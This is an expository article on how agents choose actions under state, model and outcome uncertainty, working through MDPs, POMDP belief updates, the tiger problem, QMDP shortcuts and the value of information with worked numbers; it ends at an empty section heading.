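# Choosing actions when an agent is unsure of its state and of its predictions

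## The decision problem and its three uncertainties

Decision-making under uncertainty is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know exactly what situation it is in or what its actions will do. An agent is anything that acts on what it observes, such as a person, a robot or software that advises pilots. Economists, psychologists, operations researchers and computer scientists have worked on the problem. Much of its current vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns how to behave from numerical rewards.

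Such an agent usually estimates the average reward for each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. The actual reward may fall short of the estimate because the agent misread its situation, wrongly forecast the action's effects, or was unlucky.

### States, actions and rewards

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. The robot has two states, battery high and battery low. A state is the set of facts about the agent's situation that determine what its actions will lead to. In either state the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and on a low battery it can also go home to recharge. Each action earns a reward, which is a single number. The robot gets 1 for every can and −3 if the battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. A search on a low battery goes well with probability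 β and ends in a rescue with probability 1 − β. Its expected immediate reward is therefore βr − 3(1 − β), where r is the expected number of cans from a search that goes well.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, formalizes a problem of this kind. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes an MDP using a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a) for the expected immediate reward. T and R together are the agent's model. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so the description of the state must include everything from the past that still affects the future. In an MDP the agent may be very unsure what an action will do, but it always knows which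 state it is in.

The agent's aim is to collect reward over the long run, which is often not the same as grabbing the most on the next step. Where a task has no natural end, the total could be infinite, so the usual practice is to discount. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1, and the total, known as the return, becomes

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted sum of 10. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this is also the total reward an agent should expect, without discounting, if the task has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step.

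A policy is a rule that maps what the agent knows to an action. The action value, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

The sum is over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the expected return from s′ onwards. An agent with the correct Q-values for the best policy could look up its state and take the action with the highest Q. But an error in T or R enters Q directly, and V adds the errors from all later steps.

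Often the agent cannot observe its state directly either. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot finding its way around a large office building, where a T-junction sometimes looks like an L-junction and a corridor like a corner. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers this case. It extends the MDP with a set of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

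A POMDP agent never sees the state, so its policy maps beliefs to actions. A belief is a probability distribution over the states the agent might be in, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. If the policy used only the latest observation, the robot would do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike. A single best guess about the state is better but still not enough. The robot might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, and no single location describes that.

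### Three things the agent may not know

State uncertainty is doubt about which state the agent is in. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the agent's model of the consequences of its actions is right. Chance is the uncertainty that remains even when the agent knows its state and has the right model, such as whether a wheel will slip. In the introduction to *Algorithms for Decision Making*, Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray (2022) make the same distinctions, calling chance "outcome uncertainty", and add uncertainty about what other agents will do. A single agent making its own choice can treat the behaviour of others as part of its model.

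A collision warning system for pilots, discussed by Kochenderfer and colleagues, shows how the three uncertainties differ. The system can measure the positions of nearby aircraft only to some degree of accuracy, which is state uncertainty. Pilots also vary in how fast they respond to a warning. If the designers knew the exact spread of response times, the delay on each flight would still be a matter of chance. If they have only estimated that spread from records, they face model uncertainty as well.

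A POMDP represents state uncertainty and chance but not model uncertainty, because the planner treats the probabilities in T and O as correct. In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) consider this a serious gap, because the probabilities are often estimated from data, with statistical errors, and the best policy is usually very sensitive to small changes in them. They favour models that replace each exact probability with a set of plausible ones, so that a robust rule can guard against the worst case in that set.

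Their paper also relies on an older distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains even when the probabilities are known. If a driver presses a car's accelerator twice with the same force, the car will not reach quite the same speed each time. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, someone who knows only that the car's mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg can weigh it. An agent can also have epistemic uncertainty about an aleatoric quantity, as when it knows that an action sometimes fails but not how often.

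Chance is aleatoric and model uncertainty is epistemic, but state uncertainty is harder to classify. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) counts it as aleatoric, which makes sense in its setting, where the agent gets one observation and acts once. A second observation would usually reduce the agent's uncertainty about the state, which is characteristic of epistemic uncertainty. Sensor noise is aleatoric either way. For choosing an action, the label matters less than whether the agent can get another reading and what it would have to give up to get it.

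### Expected utility

The agent still needs a way to set good outcomes against bad ones, and the standard way is expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(x | a) U(x)

where x runs over the possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Taking an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has utility 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, for an average of 4, so the walker should take the umbrella. Now change the utilities to 4 for carrying it, 8 for walking dry without it and 2 for getting wet. The order of the outcomes is the same as before, yet leaving the umbrella at home now wins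 by 4.4 to 4. A ranking of outcomes is therefore too little to go on, and the agent has to know how much better one is than another.

Utility also differs from money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 or nothing, but a pauper could not. If a large loss would be especially bad for the agent, the utilities should reflect that before they are averaged. A reinforcement learner that maximises expected return in effect uses its return as its utility.

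### A choice between a gamble and a sure thing

Suppose an agent has to choose once between two actions. Action A pays 10 if all goes as predicted and −100 otherwise. Action B always pays 2. (B is what Simeone calls a "safe" action, a default that gives up peak performance for a predictable result.) The payoffs are utilities. The agent's sensors indicate a state in which A should work, and the agent is 95% confident that they are right. On that figure alone, A is worth

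0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 9.5 − 5 = 4.5

and the agent should choose A.

This calculation assumes that the prediction always comes true when the agent has the state right. Suppose instead that the prediction, too, is only 95% reliable, and that the two kinds of error are independent. The probability that the agent is right on both counts is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and A is worth

0.9025 × 10 + 0.0975 × (−100) = 9.025 − 9.75 = −0.725

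B is now the better choice by 2.725 because the agent no longer treats its forecast as certain. The payoffs are the same, and the agent is as sure of its state as before.

If p is the probability that everything goes as predicted, the expected value of A is 110p − 100. This is higher than B's value of 2 when p is above 102/110, or about 0.927. An agent that is 95% sure of its state should therefore choose A only if its prediction holds more than about 97.6% of the time.

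The value of A in this example depends on the assumption that the two errors are independent. If they never occurred together, the joint confidence would be 0.90 and A would be worth −1. If they always occurred together, it would be 0.95 and A would be worth 4.5 again. So an agent that has only the two separate percentages can't yet tell which action is better. The example also assigns the full loss of 100 to every mistake, whereas in many real cases the agent may misread its state and come to no harm.

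Suppose A also fails by chance 2 times in 100, even when the agent has both the state and the model right. This adds a third factor of 0.98. Alone, it would matter little, since A would still be worth 7.8. Combined with the other two doubts, it lowers the joint probability to about 0.884 and the value of A to about −2.7. A better sensor could raise the first 0.95 and more experience with A could raise the second, but neither would change the 0.98.

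### Why reward times confidence is the wrong rule

An action's expected utility includes what happens when the agent is mistaken, so multiplying the promised reward by the agent's confidence in it gives only part of the total. For A, this product is 0.9025 × 10 = 9.025, which appears to beat B's 2 easily. But the cases where the agent is mistaken contribute −9.75, so A's expected utility is −0.725.

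| Probability that A goes as predicted | Expected utility of A | Reward times confidence | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 9.5 | A |
| 0.927 | 2 | 9.27 | tie |
| 0.9025 | −0.725 | 9.025 | B |
| 0.5 | −45 | 5 | B |
| 0.2 | −78 | 2 | B |

An agent using the product would keep choosing A until its confidence fell to 0.2, where A loses 78 on average. It would do the same if a mistake meant losing 1,000, because the calculation doesn't include the loss from a mistake.

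If r is the promised reward and m is the action's utility when the agent is mistaken, the expected utility is pr + (1 − p)m. The shortcut keeps only pr. Unless the agent is completely certain, the two are equal only when m is zero. In the walker's first set of utilities, getting wet scores 0, so the shortcut gives the right answer. In the second set, getting wet scores 2. The shortcut then gives leaving the umbrella at home a value of 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 and has the walker carry it, even though leaving it is better. The shortcut therefore makes the agent too bold when m is negative and too timid when m is positive.

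The shortcut's recommendation depends on where the zero of the utility scale is placed, even though that placement is arbitrary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes which action has the highest expected utility. If we add 100 to every utility, A yields 110 or 0 and B yields 102. Expected utility still favours B by 2.725, but the shortcut, which previously favoured A, now gives A 99.275 and favours B. Setting the zero at the utility of a mistake, as this example does, corrects the shortcut here. However, the agent must then know that utility, which the shortcut was supposed to save it from working out, and the repair fails when there are two risky actions whose mistakes have different utilities.

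Rewards in a sequential task need a little more care than utilities in a single choice. Sutton and Barto note that in a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward does not change how policies compare, since every state's value rises by c/(1 − γ). In a task that can end, adding a constant can change which policy is best. If each step in a maze gives a reward of −1, the agent does best to get out quickly. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, which gives the agent a reason to stay inside.

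The agent first turns its sensor reading into a belief about its state. It then uses its model to predict what each action would lead to from every state it might be in, and averages the results, including any mistakes, into one value per action. Finally, it compares those values and acts.

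## Turning sensor readings into a belief about the state

An agent that cannot see its state works from its belief. After taking action a and observing o, it replaces the old belief b with a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum is over the old states s, and T and O are the transition and observation functions in the agent's model.

The agent can do this in three steps. It first predicts the probability of each state s′ by adding up the probabilities of arriving there from every state it might have been in. It then multiplies each prediction by the probability of observing o in s′. The products usually sum to less than 1, so the agent normalises them by dividing each by their total, P(o | a, b), which is the probability of observing o given the action a and the old belief b.

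Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. Square 3 is the goal, which the agent recognises when it gets there, and the other three look identical. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise. If the agent runs into the end of the row, it stays where it is. Suppose the agent starts with equal belief in squares 1, 2 and 4, moves east and does not see the goal.

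| Square | Old belief | Predicted | Weighted | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| 3 (goal) | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.450 |

If the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief in square 4 rises to 0.736, because an agent that started west of the goal would probably have reached it by now. Squares 1 and 2 keep some probability because at least one of the moves may have gone the wrong way.

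The update uses only the old belief, the last action and the last observation, so the agent can discard everything earlier. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a "sufficient statistic" for the agent's history. Two agents with different pasts but the same belief face the same probabilities from then on, and neither would choose better by consulting its history. A planner can therefore treat the POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs, in which action a has expected immediate reward Σ b(s) R(s, a).

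As Kaelbling and colleagues note, this appears to reward the agent for merely believing that it is in a good state. That is harmless when the agent's model is correct, because the belief then matches the true probability of each state, but an agent with a wrong model of its sensors may expect rewards it will not get.

### The tiger problem

The same paper uses a small problem to show how much an agent should listen before it acts. The agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the reward door earns 10, and opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger placed at random.

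If p is the probability that a door is safe, opening it is worth 110p − 100, as with the gamble in the previous section. Without any information p is 0.5 and opening is worth −45. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing and the agent only has to weight and normalise. One report that the tiger is on the left raises the probability that it is there to 0.85, and opening the right-hand door is then worth −6.5. A second report of the same kind gives

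0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 / 0.745 = 0.970

and the right-hand door is now worth about +6.7.

When the problem goes on indefinitely with discounting, the optimal policy is to listen until one side has a lead of two reports and then open the other door. The agent can follow this policy by keeping a running count instead of a probability. With one step left, it should open a door if it is at least 90% sure and otherwise listen. With two steps left, it should listen first, however sure it is, because opening a door would move the tiger and leave the agent ignorant of its location for the last step.

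If listening is right only 65% of the time, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent should wait until one side has five more reports than the other. Odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, make it easier to see why the agent can track just this difference. If a sensor is right with probability r on either side, each report multiplies the odds of the side it indicates by r/(1 − r), and a report for the other side divides them by the same amount. Opposite reports therefore cancel, and only the difference between the two counts matters.

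The multiplier is 5.67 at 85% reliability but only 1.86 at 65%. Opening a door breaks even at odds of 10 to 1. The better sensor passes that level at a lead of two, with odds of 32 to 1. The worse one reaches 6.4 to 1 at a lead of three, 11.9 at four and 22 at five. At a lead of four, opening would already have an expected reward of about +1.5, but the expected benefit of one more reading outweighs its penalty. The next section explains why.

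The tiger example starts with even odds, which is unusual. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a rare event. An agent moves around an office laid out as a grid of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. Its coffee sensor is 99% reliable, both at detecting a machine and at staying silent when there is none. Before the sensor fires, the odds that the agent's square has a coffee machine are 2 to 106. A detection multiplies those odds by 99, which gives a probability of only 0.65. Over many visits to random squares, the sensor would produce about one false alarm for every two correct detections. A second, independent detection on the same square would raise the probability to 0.995.

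Parac and colleagues use such probabilities to teach an agent tasks with several stages, such as visiting the coffee machine and then the office. The agent must work out the stages from its unreliable record of events. Their method draws several possible histories from each record and looks for a simple description of the task that fits most of them. In tests with discrete and continuous states and various noise levels, it did about as well as agents given a hand-written description of the task, and better than agents that used a recurrent neural network as memory. The method assumes that the agent knows for certain when the task has ended, and it does not revise its estimates of how reliable the sensors are.

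### A misjudged sensor

An agent can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still reach the wrong belief, because the sensor's reliability is one of the numbers it puts in. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem assumes that listening is 85% reliable when the true figure is 65%. After a lead of two it believes with probability 0.970 that it knows where the tiger is, and it expects to gain 6.7 by opening a door. The correct probability is

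0.65² / (0.65² + 0.35²) = 0.4225 / 0.545 = 0.775

so opening is worth about −14.7. The agent will meet the tiger on 22.5% of its openings, when it expected to do so on 3%.

The opposite mistake does much less harm. The next table gives the average result per opened door, including the penalty for listening but without discounting.

| True reliability | Lead the agent waits for | Average number of reports | Chance of opening the tiger's door | Average total per door |
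|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2 | 2.7 | 3.0% | +4.0 |
| 85% | 5 | 7.1 | 0.02% | +2.8 |
| 65% | 2 | 3.7 | 22.5% | −18.4 |
| 65% | 5 | 15.2 | 4.3% | −10.0 |

An agent that overrates a 65% sensor loses an extra 8.4 per door, while one that underrates an 85% sensor gives up only 1.2. Underrating costs a few unnecessary reports at 1 each, but overrating leads to more encounters with the tiger at 100 each. In a problem where delay was expensive and mistakes were cheap, the comparison could come out the other way. (With the 65% sensor even the better policy loses 10 per door. The agent has no way to leave the game, however, and listening for ever would cost more per step.)

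The agent could discover its mistake by comparing successive reports about the same tiger. Two independent reports disagree 25.5% of the time if the sensor is 85% reliable and 45.5% of the time if it is 65% reliable. The agent could also test its calibration by comparing its stated probabilities with what it finds behind the doors, which a later section covers. The belief update includes neither check because it takes the observation function as given.

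### Reports that share their errors

In a POMDP, the probability of an observation depends only on the last action and the state it led to. So, given the state, an error in one reading doesn't make an error in the next more likely. Real sensors often break this assumption. An echo in the room could make the tiger sound as if it were on the left every time the agent listens, and two cameras behind the same dirty windscreen will tend to miss the same pedestrian.

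In the extreme case, the second report always repeats the first and so adds no information. The correct belief stays at 0.85, and opening a door is worth −6.5. An agent that treats the reports as independent reaches a belief of 0.970 and expects +6.7 from opening a door. After five identical reports its belief is 0.9998, although it has only one report's worth of evidence.

Partial dependence is enough to spoil the decision. Let the second report copy the first half of the time and be a fresh reading otherwise. When both point the same way, the probability that they are right is

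(0.85 × 0.925) / (0.85 × 0.925 + 0.15 × 0.575) = 0.901

and opening is worth about −0.9. The agent should therefore keep listening, even though it has two agreeing reports from a sensor whose individual accuracy it knows exactly. Shared errors also undermine the check on reliability described above. Reports that copy each other seldom disagree, so an agent that judges its sensor by how often the reports agree will think better of it than it should.

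The remedy is to include the shared cause in the state. If the state records whether there is an echo as well as where the tiger is, the reports can be independent given this larger state. The agent then updates a belief about both, and treats a long run of identical reports partly as evidence of an echo. Kaelbling and colleagues mention a similar conversion for observations that depend on the previous state, which also enlarges the state space. Many methods instead assume the problem does not arise. Parac and colleagues, for instance, let the probability of each event depend only on that event's own sensor, an assumption they describe as common in such work.

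### Degraded and changing sensors

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Finite Reliability Representations*, measure what a sensor loses when it gets worse by comparing the probabilities two beliefs give to the next observation. The distance between the beliefs is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of observations. If the distance is zero, the next reading cannot help tell the beliefs apart.

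With the better sensor, this distance is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 for an agent certain that the tiger is on the left and another certain that it is on the right. Yoon and Kim prove that replacing the real report, with probability λ, with a random one unrelated to the state multiplies the distance between any two beliefs by exactly 1 − λ. The 65% sensor is equivalent to the 85% sensor with four in seven reports replaced by a coin toss, so the distance falls to 3/7 of 0.70, or 0.30. They also prove that scrambling a sensor's reports further, in any way, cannot increase the distance.

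Yoon and Kim divide the possible beliefs into "reliability cells" to decide how coarse an agent's belief may be. Within a cell, the optimal value of each action varies by no more than a tolerance ε. The agent can then use a single action for the whole cell, and its loss compared with the optimal policy for the same sensor is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 2. The bound does not include what the agent loses by having a poor sensor.

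Yoon and Kim warn that a noisier sensor does not always need fewer cells, since doubt about the state may matter more to the decision when readings are poor. Similarly, the agent in the tiger problem needs more memory with a worse sensor, because at 65% reliability it has to keep count up to a lead of five instead of two. Yoon and Kim's results are theorems about models in which the noise level is known, and their paper adds numerical examples of how to certify the cells.

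Outside such models the noise level often changes. Yoon (2026) points out in *Active Noise Floor Estimation for Reliability-Optimal POMDPs* that a stereo camera may judge depth well on textured surfaces and badly near glass. Suppose that listening for the tiger is 95% reliable on quiet days and 75% reliable on windy ones, and that half of all days are windy. An agent that uses the average of 85% will open a door at a lead of two in any weather, expecting +6.7. But at that lead its belief should be 0.997 on a quiet day, when opening is worth +9.7, and 0.90 on a windy day, when opening is worth −1. An agent that can detect the wind should use a separate reliability for each kind of day. If it cannot, it has to treat the wind as another hidden part of the state.

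The agent may also be able to test the sensor, for instance by pointing it at something whose position it already knows. Yoon asks when a test is worth the time and energy it takes. His answer depends on the guarantee that the reliability cells provide. He defines the value of noise information as the expected extra guaranteed loss from using cells designed for the agent's estimate of the noise instead of the true noise. The agent runs a test only if the expected reduction in this extra loss outweighs the time and energy required. In the tiger problem, whether the sensor is 85% or 65% reliable matters because it changes how long the agent should listen. The difference between 85% and 85.1% would hardly ever be worth a test, however unsure the agent was about it.

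Yoon tried the rule on a simulated ground vehicle whose sensor noise sometimes jumped and sometimes drifted. Over 50 trials, he compared it with a rule that ran a test whenever the agent was very uncertain about the noise. His rule detected jumps earlier, followed the drift with a smaller average error and used far fewer tests. Only the sensor noise was unknown in this experiment, although the theory also covers unreliable actuators. Yoon also proved that the agent's noise estimate converges to the true value if the noise is steady, the readings are informative enough and the agent's model of the readings is correct. If that model is wrong, the rule may underestimate the danger.

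### Sensors that fail openly

Some sensors give either the exact value or nothing. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) studies systems in which several such sensors each monitor one part of the state. When all of them report at once, the agent's belief puts probability 1 on the true state. Three sensors that each report 90% of the time, independently of one another, would all report on about 73% of steps. On other steps, the agent updates its belief in the usual way. A missing reading is also an observation, and it is informative if the sensor fails more often in some states than in others.

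A sensor can be much more useful if the agent can tell when it has failed. The 85% tiger sensor is equivalent to one that reports the true side 70% of the time and a random side otherwise, without indicating which it has done. If it gave no report instead of a random one, the distance that Yoon and Kim use would still be 0.70 between the two certain beliefs, but the agent could safely open a door after the first report it received. The agent would need 1.4 attempts on average and earn about 8.6 per door, compared with 4.0 before. The sensor provides information on the same share of attempts in both cases, so the whole gain comes from knowing which attempts those are.

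Asadi and colleagues prove that occasional certainty about the state also makes planning easier. For POMDPs in general, no algorithm can compute or even approximate the best long-run average reward. If every possible step has some chance of revealing the new state exactly, an algorithm can approximate this reward to any accuracy in exponential time. They also prove that the problem is among the hardest that can be solved in exponential time, so large systems remain impractical to solve in the worst case. In principle, a designer could use the algorithm to decide whether to buy better sensors, by comparing the gain in long-run reward with the extra cost.

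### A driving agent that knows when its vision is wrong

By this reasoning, telling an agent when its perception has failed should help it. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent controlled only the accelerator and brake, and had to drive 150 metres along a straight road as fast as possible behind two vehicles that braked from time to time. It saw a coarse overhead image of the road, with other vehicles marked, and had readings such as its own speed. It received a reward of 100 for finishing and a penalty of 50 for failing, with a further reward for speed along the way. Colliding, running out of time and not setting off soon enough all counted as failures.

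The experimenters made the agent's perception unreliable by removing vehicles from the image: the nearest vehicle ahead, both vehicles ahead, the one behind, or every vehicle except the agent's own. They trained three agents for two million time steps each, using proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning method. One agent trained with a correct image, another with vehicles disappearing and no warning, and the third with the same disappearances and a code identifying which kind of error was present. In the main test, the errors changed during each of 60 drives.

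| Result with changing errors | Trained on a correct image | Trained with errors, no warning | Trained with errors and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the route | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| Average distance driven | 53 m | 133 m | 116 m |
| Average length of a drive (time steps) | 552 | 3,818 | 2,516 |
| Share of actions that were braking | 22% | 70% | 57% |
| Average gap to the vehicle ahead | 23 m | 38 m | 29 m |

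The first agent learned to act as if its image were always correct. It finished 85% of its drives when the image was correct but crashed every time a vehicle ahead was missing from the image for the whole drive. The second agent learned to be cautious. When all other vehicles disappeared from its view, it braked on 95% of steps and usually stayed stopped on the road until time had nearly run out.

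The warnings made the third agent bolder. It drove about a third faster than the second, braked less and followed more closely. In one drive that the experimenters examined in detail, it dropped back gradually when a vehicle ahead was hidden and closed up when the only hidden vehicle was behind it. Grabowsky and colleagues conclude in their abstract that an informed agent generally completes the task faster while taking account of risk. Their results support the claim about speed better than the claim about risk. The informed agent finished less often than the uninformed one in all five test conditions, by 25 percentage points with changing errors and by 10 points even when the image was correct. On average, its drives ended well before the time limit, so many of its failures were probably collisions.

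An agent that used the warnings optimally would do at least as well as one without them, because it could always ignore them. The informed agent also did not give up safe arrivals for a higher total reward. With changing errors, its reward was about 16% lower than the uninformed agent's, though this difference was within the normal variation between drives. It is more likely that training did not teach the agent to use the warnings well. Luck may also have contributed to the gap, since the comparison used only one selected policy for each kind of training.

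The agents also lacked a belief in this section's sense, because their policies mapped the current observation to an action with no memory of earlier images. When the vehicle ahead vanished, the warning indicated that something was there but not where. A belief update would have carried the vehicle's last known position forward through the prediction step. The experiment did not include an agent with both the warning and memory.

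## Choosing an action when the state is uncertain

An agent can hold the right belief about its state, have a correct model, and still choose badly. Ideally it would plan over every belief it might later hold, but this is usually too slow to do exactly. Designers therefore often begin with an easier problem, a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent always sees its state. Solving the MDP gives an action value Q_MDP(s, a) for every state s and action a. The agent then needs a rule for using these values when it does not know s.

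### Shortcuts from the fully observed problem

The simplest rule is to act as if the most likely state were the true one:

π(b) = argmax_a Q_MDP(s*, a), where s* = argmax_s b(s)

Here "argmax" means the option that makes the quantity after it largest. Spaan (2012) points out in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that this rule ignores the uncertainty in the belief. The agent does the same thing whether it is 51% or 99% sure of s*. According to Brooks (2007) in *Parametric POMDPs for Planning in Continuous State Spaces*, the dominant approach to robot localisation already maintains a full belief about the robot's position. The rule uses only the peak of that belief.

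Voting uses the whole belief. Each state votes for the action that would be best in it, and the votes count in proportion to the states' probabilities:

π(b) = argmax_a Σ b(s) · [a is best in s]

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. This rule ignores the stakes, so a state in which an action is slightly better than the alternatives counts as much as an equally likely state in which the same action would be a disaster.

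The third shortcut, QMDP, averages the action values themselves:

π(b) = argmax_a Σ b(s) Q_MDP(s, a)

Q_MDP calculates expected utility over the states the agent might be in now, so it accounts for the stakes. But it calculates every value as if the agent will see its state from the next step onwards.

The three shortcuts can all disagree. Suppose a delivery robot is in one of three rooms and its actions have the following values.

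| Action | Room 1 (belief 0.4) | Room 2 (belief 0.3) | Room 3 (belief 0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Go right | −20 | 10 | 10 | −2 |
| Stay | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The most-likely-state rule sends the robot left because room 1 is the most probable. Voting sends it right because that is the best action in two rooms with a combined probability of 0.6, even though going right loses 2 on average. QMDP has it stay, which is the best of the three actions. None of the rules accounts for the value of finding out which room the robot is in.

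### QMDP and the tiger

In the tiger problem, listening is not the best action in either state, so an agent that uses the most-likely-state rule or voting never listens. It opens a door at once, losing 45 on average. The tiger then moves, and the agent again opens a door without listening.

QMDP does much better. An agent that could see the tiger would earn 10 on every step, so the MDP's value from the next step onwards is 10/(1 − γ) whatever the agent does now, and this term cancels when actions are compared. The agent therefore compares −1 for listening with 110p − 100 for opening a door that is safe with probability p. It opens the door once p passes 0.90, which is the correct threshold when only one step is left.

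With an 85% sensor, a lead of two reports takes the belief to 0.970, so QMDP happens to give the optimal policy. With a 65% sensor, QMDP opens at a lead of four, where the belief is 0.922, while the optimal policy waits for a lead of five. QMDP opens too early because it leaves out the chance to respond to the next report. Opening at a lead of four has an expected reward of about 1.5. Another report would agree with the lead with probability 0.627, and opening would then be worth 5.2. If it disagreed, the lead would fall to three and opening would be worth −4.9, but the agent could keep listening instead. With γ = 0.75, the long-run value at a lead of four is −0.37 for listening and −1.21 for opening, both negative because the sensor is so poor.

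Stopping one report early does little harm. QMDP's worse fault is that its policies never act to gain information, as Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman warn in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*. A QMDP agent in the tiger problem listens only because listening is the way to pass a step with the smallest penalty. If it also had a "wait" action that carried no penalty and revealed nothing, it would value waiting exactly 1 more than listening. Its belief would stay at 0.5 and it would wait forever, even if listening were 100% accurate.

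The next table gives the expected discounted reward from the start of the problem, again with γ = 0.75.

| Rule | 85% sensor | 65% sensor | 85% sensor with free waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely state, or voting | −180 | −180 | −180 |
| QMDP | 1.93 | −3.68 | 0 |
| Planning over beliefs | 1.93 | −3.57 | 1.93 |

The waiting agent also overestimates its future reward. It computes a value of 30 for waiting because its calculation assumes it will know where the tiger is from the next step on, but it receives no reward.

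QMDP never underestimates what the agent can achieve, because seeing the state cannot hurt an agent that plans correctly. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that a planning step with QMDP gives a value at least as high as an exact step. It also shows that a tighter estimate, the fast informed bound, lies between the two. This bound assumes that the agent learns each state one step late. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) gives an example in which both estimates lead to the wrong choice. The agent can do no better than a guess worth 0.5, but QMDP gives an action w a value of γ because it assumes the agent will know the state afterwards and guess correctly. Both QMDP and the fast informed bound rank w above guessing immediately.

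### Planning over future beliefs

Planning over beliefs removes the assumption that doubt will end. The value of a belief is

V(b) = max_a [ Σ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ P(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

where the first sum is over states, the second is over observations, and b′ is the belief that results from doing a and observing o. Since V(b′) contains a maximum of its own, the planner works out a separate best action for each observation the agent might receive. An informative action raises the total because the agent can do different things after different observations. After an uninformative one, b′ is the same whatever o turns out to be, and the agent has nothing new to respond to.

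Listening can therefore be treated like any other action. It has an immediate reward of −1, and its observations change the agent's belief. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that nearly every action affects both the world and the agent's information. For example, a robot that drives forward into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end.

Spaan gives an example in which the agent must look several steps ahead to see any benefit. Its first action takes it at random to one of two states that look identical. Action b leads to a reward of 1 in one state, and action c does in the other. Taking a third action twice returns the agent to the same state, but on the way it passes a place that looks different in the two cases, so the detour changes only its belief. A belief planner takes into account that the agent could then choose correctly between b and c. A QMDP agent expects to know the state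 anyway, so it has no reason to make the detour.

### What a reading is worth

The value of information is the difference between how well the agent can expect to do if it sees an observation before choosing and how well it can expect to do without it:

VOI = Σ P(o) max_a EU(a | o) − max_a EU(a)

Suppose the agent plays the tiger game once, without discounting, and can walk away for 0. One report from the 85% sensor has taken its belief to 0.85. Opening a door is worth −6.5, so without more information it should walk away. If it listens again, the two reports are both right with probability 0.7225 and both wrong with probability 0.0225. Otherwise they conflict and it walks away. The second reading is worth

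0.7225 × 10 − 0.0225 × 100 = 4.975

and 3.975 remains after the penalty of 1 for listening.

A reading has value only if it could change what the agent does. At a lead of three reports, a fourth report is worth nothing by itself, because the agent would open the same door whatever it indicated. At a lead of two, another report is worth 1.11, because a contrary report would take the belief back to 0.85 and the agent could then decline to open. That value is slightly more than the penalty for listening, so in a single game the agent should wait for a lead of three. In the repeated game with γ = 0.75, it should open at two, because listening also delays every later reward.

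An agent that values reports one at a time may leave a game that is worth playing. At the start, a single report has no value because it would raise the agent's belief only to 0.85, and the agent would leave with or without it. But two reports together increase the expected reward by 4.975, before subtracting the total penalty of 2 for obtaining them. Kaelbling and colleagues describe planning in a POMDP as like a value-of-information calculation, "only more complex". One reason for the added complexity is that reports can have value together even when one alone has none.

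No sensor can be worth more than perfect information. The robot in the three-room example is guaranteed 5 by staying and would get 10 if it knew which room it was in, so no sensor is worth more than 5 to it. A reading's value cannot be negative if the reading is free, does not disturb the world and comes from a correctly modelled sensor, because the agent can always ignore it.

### The cost of planning exactly

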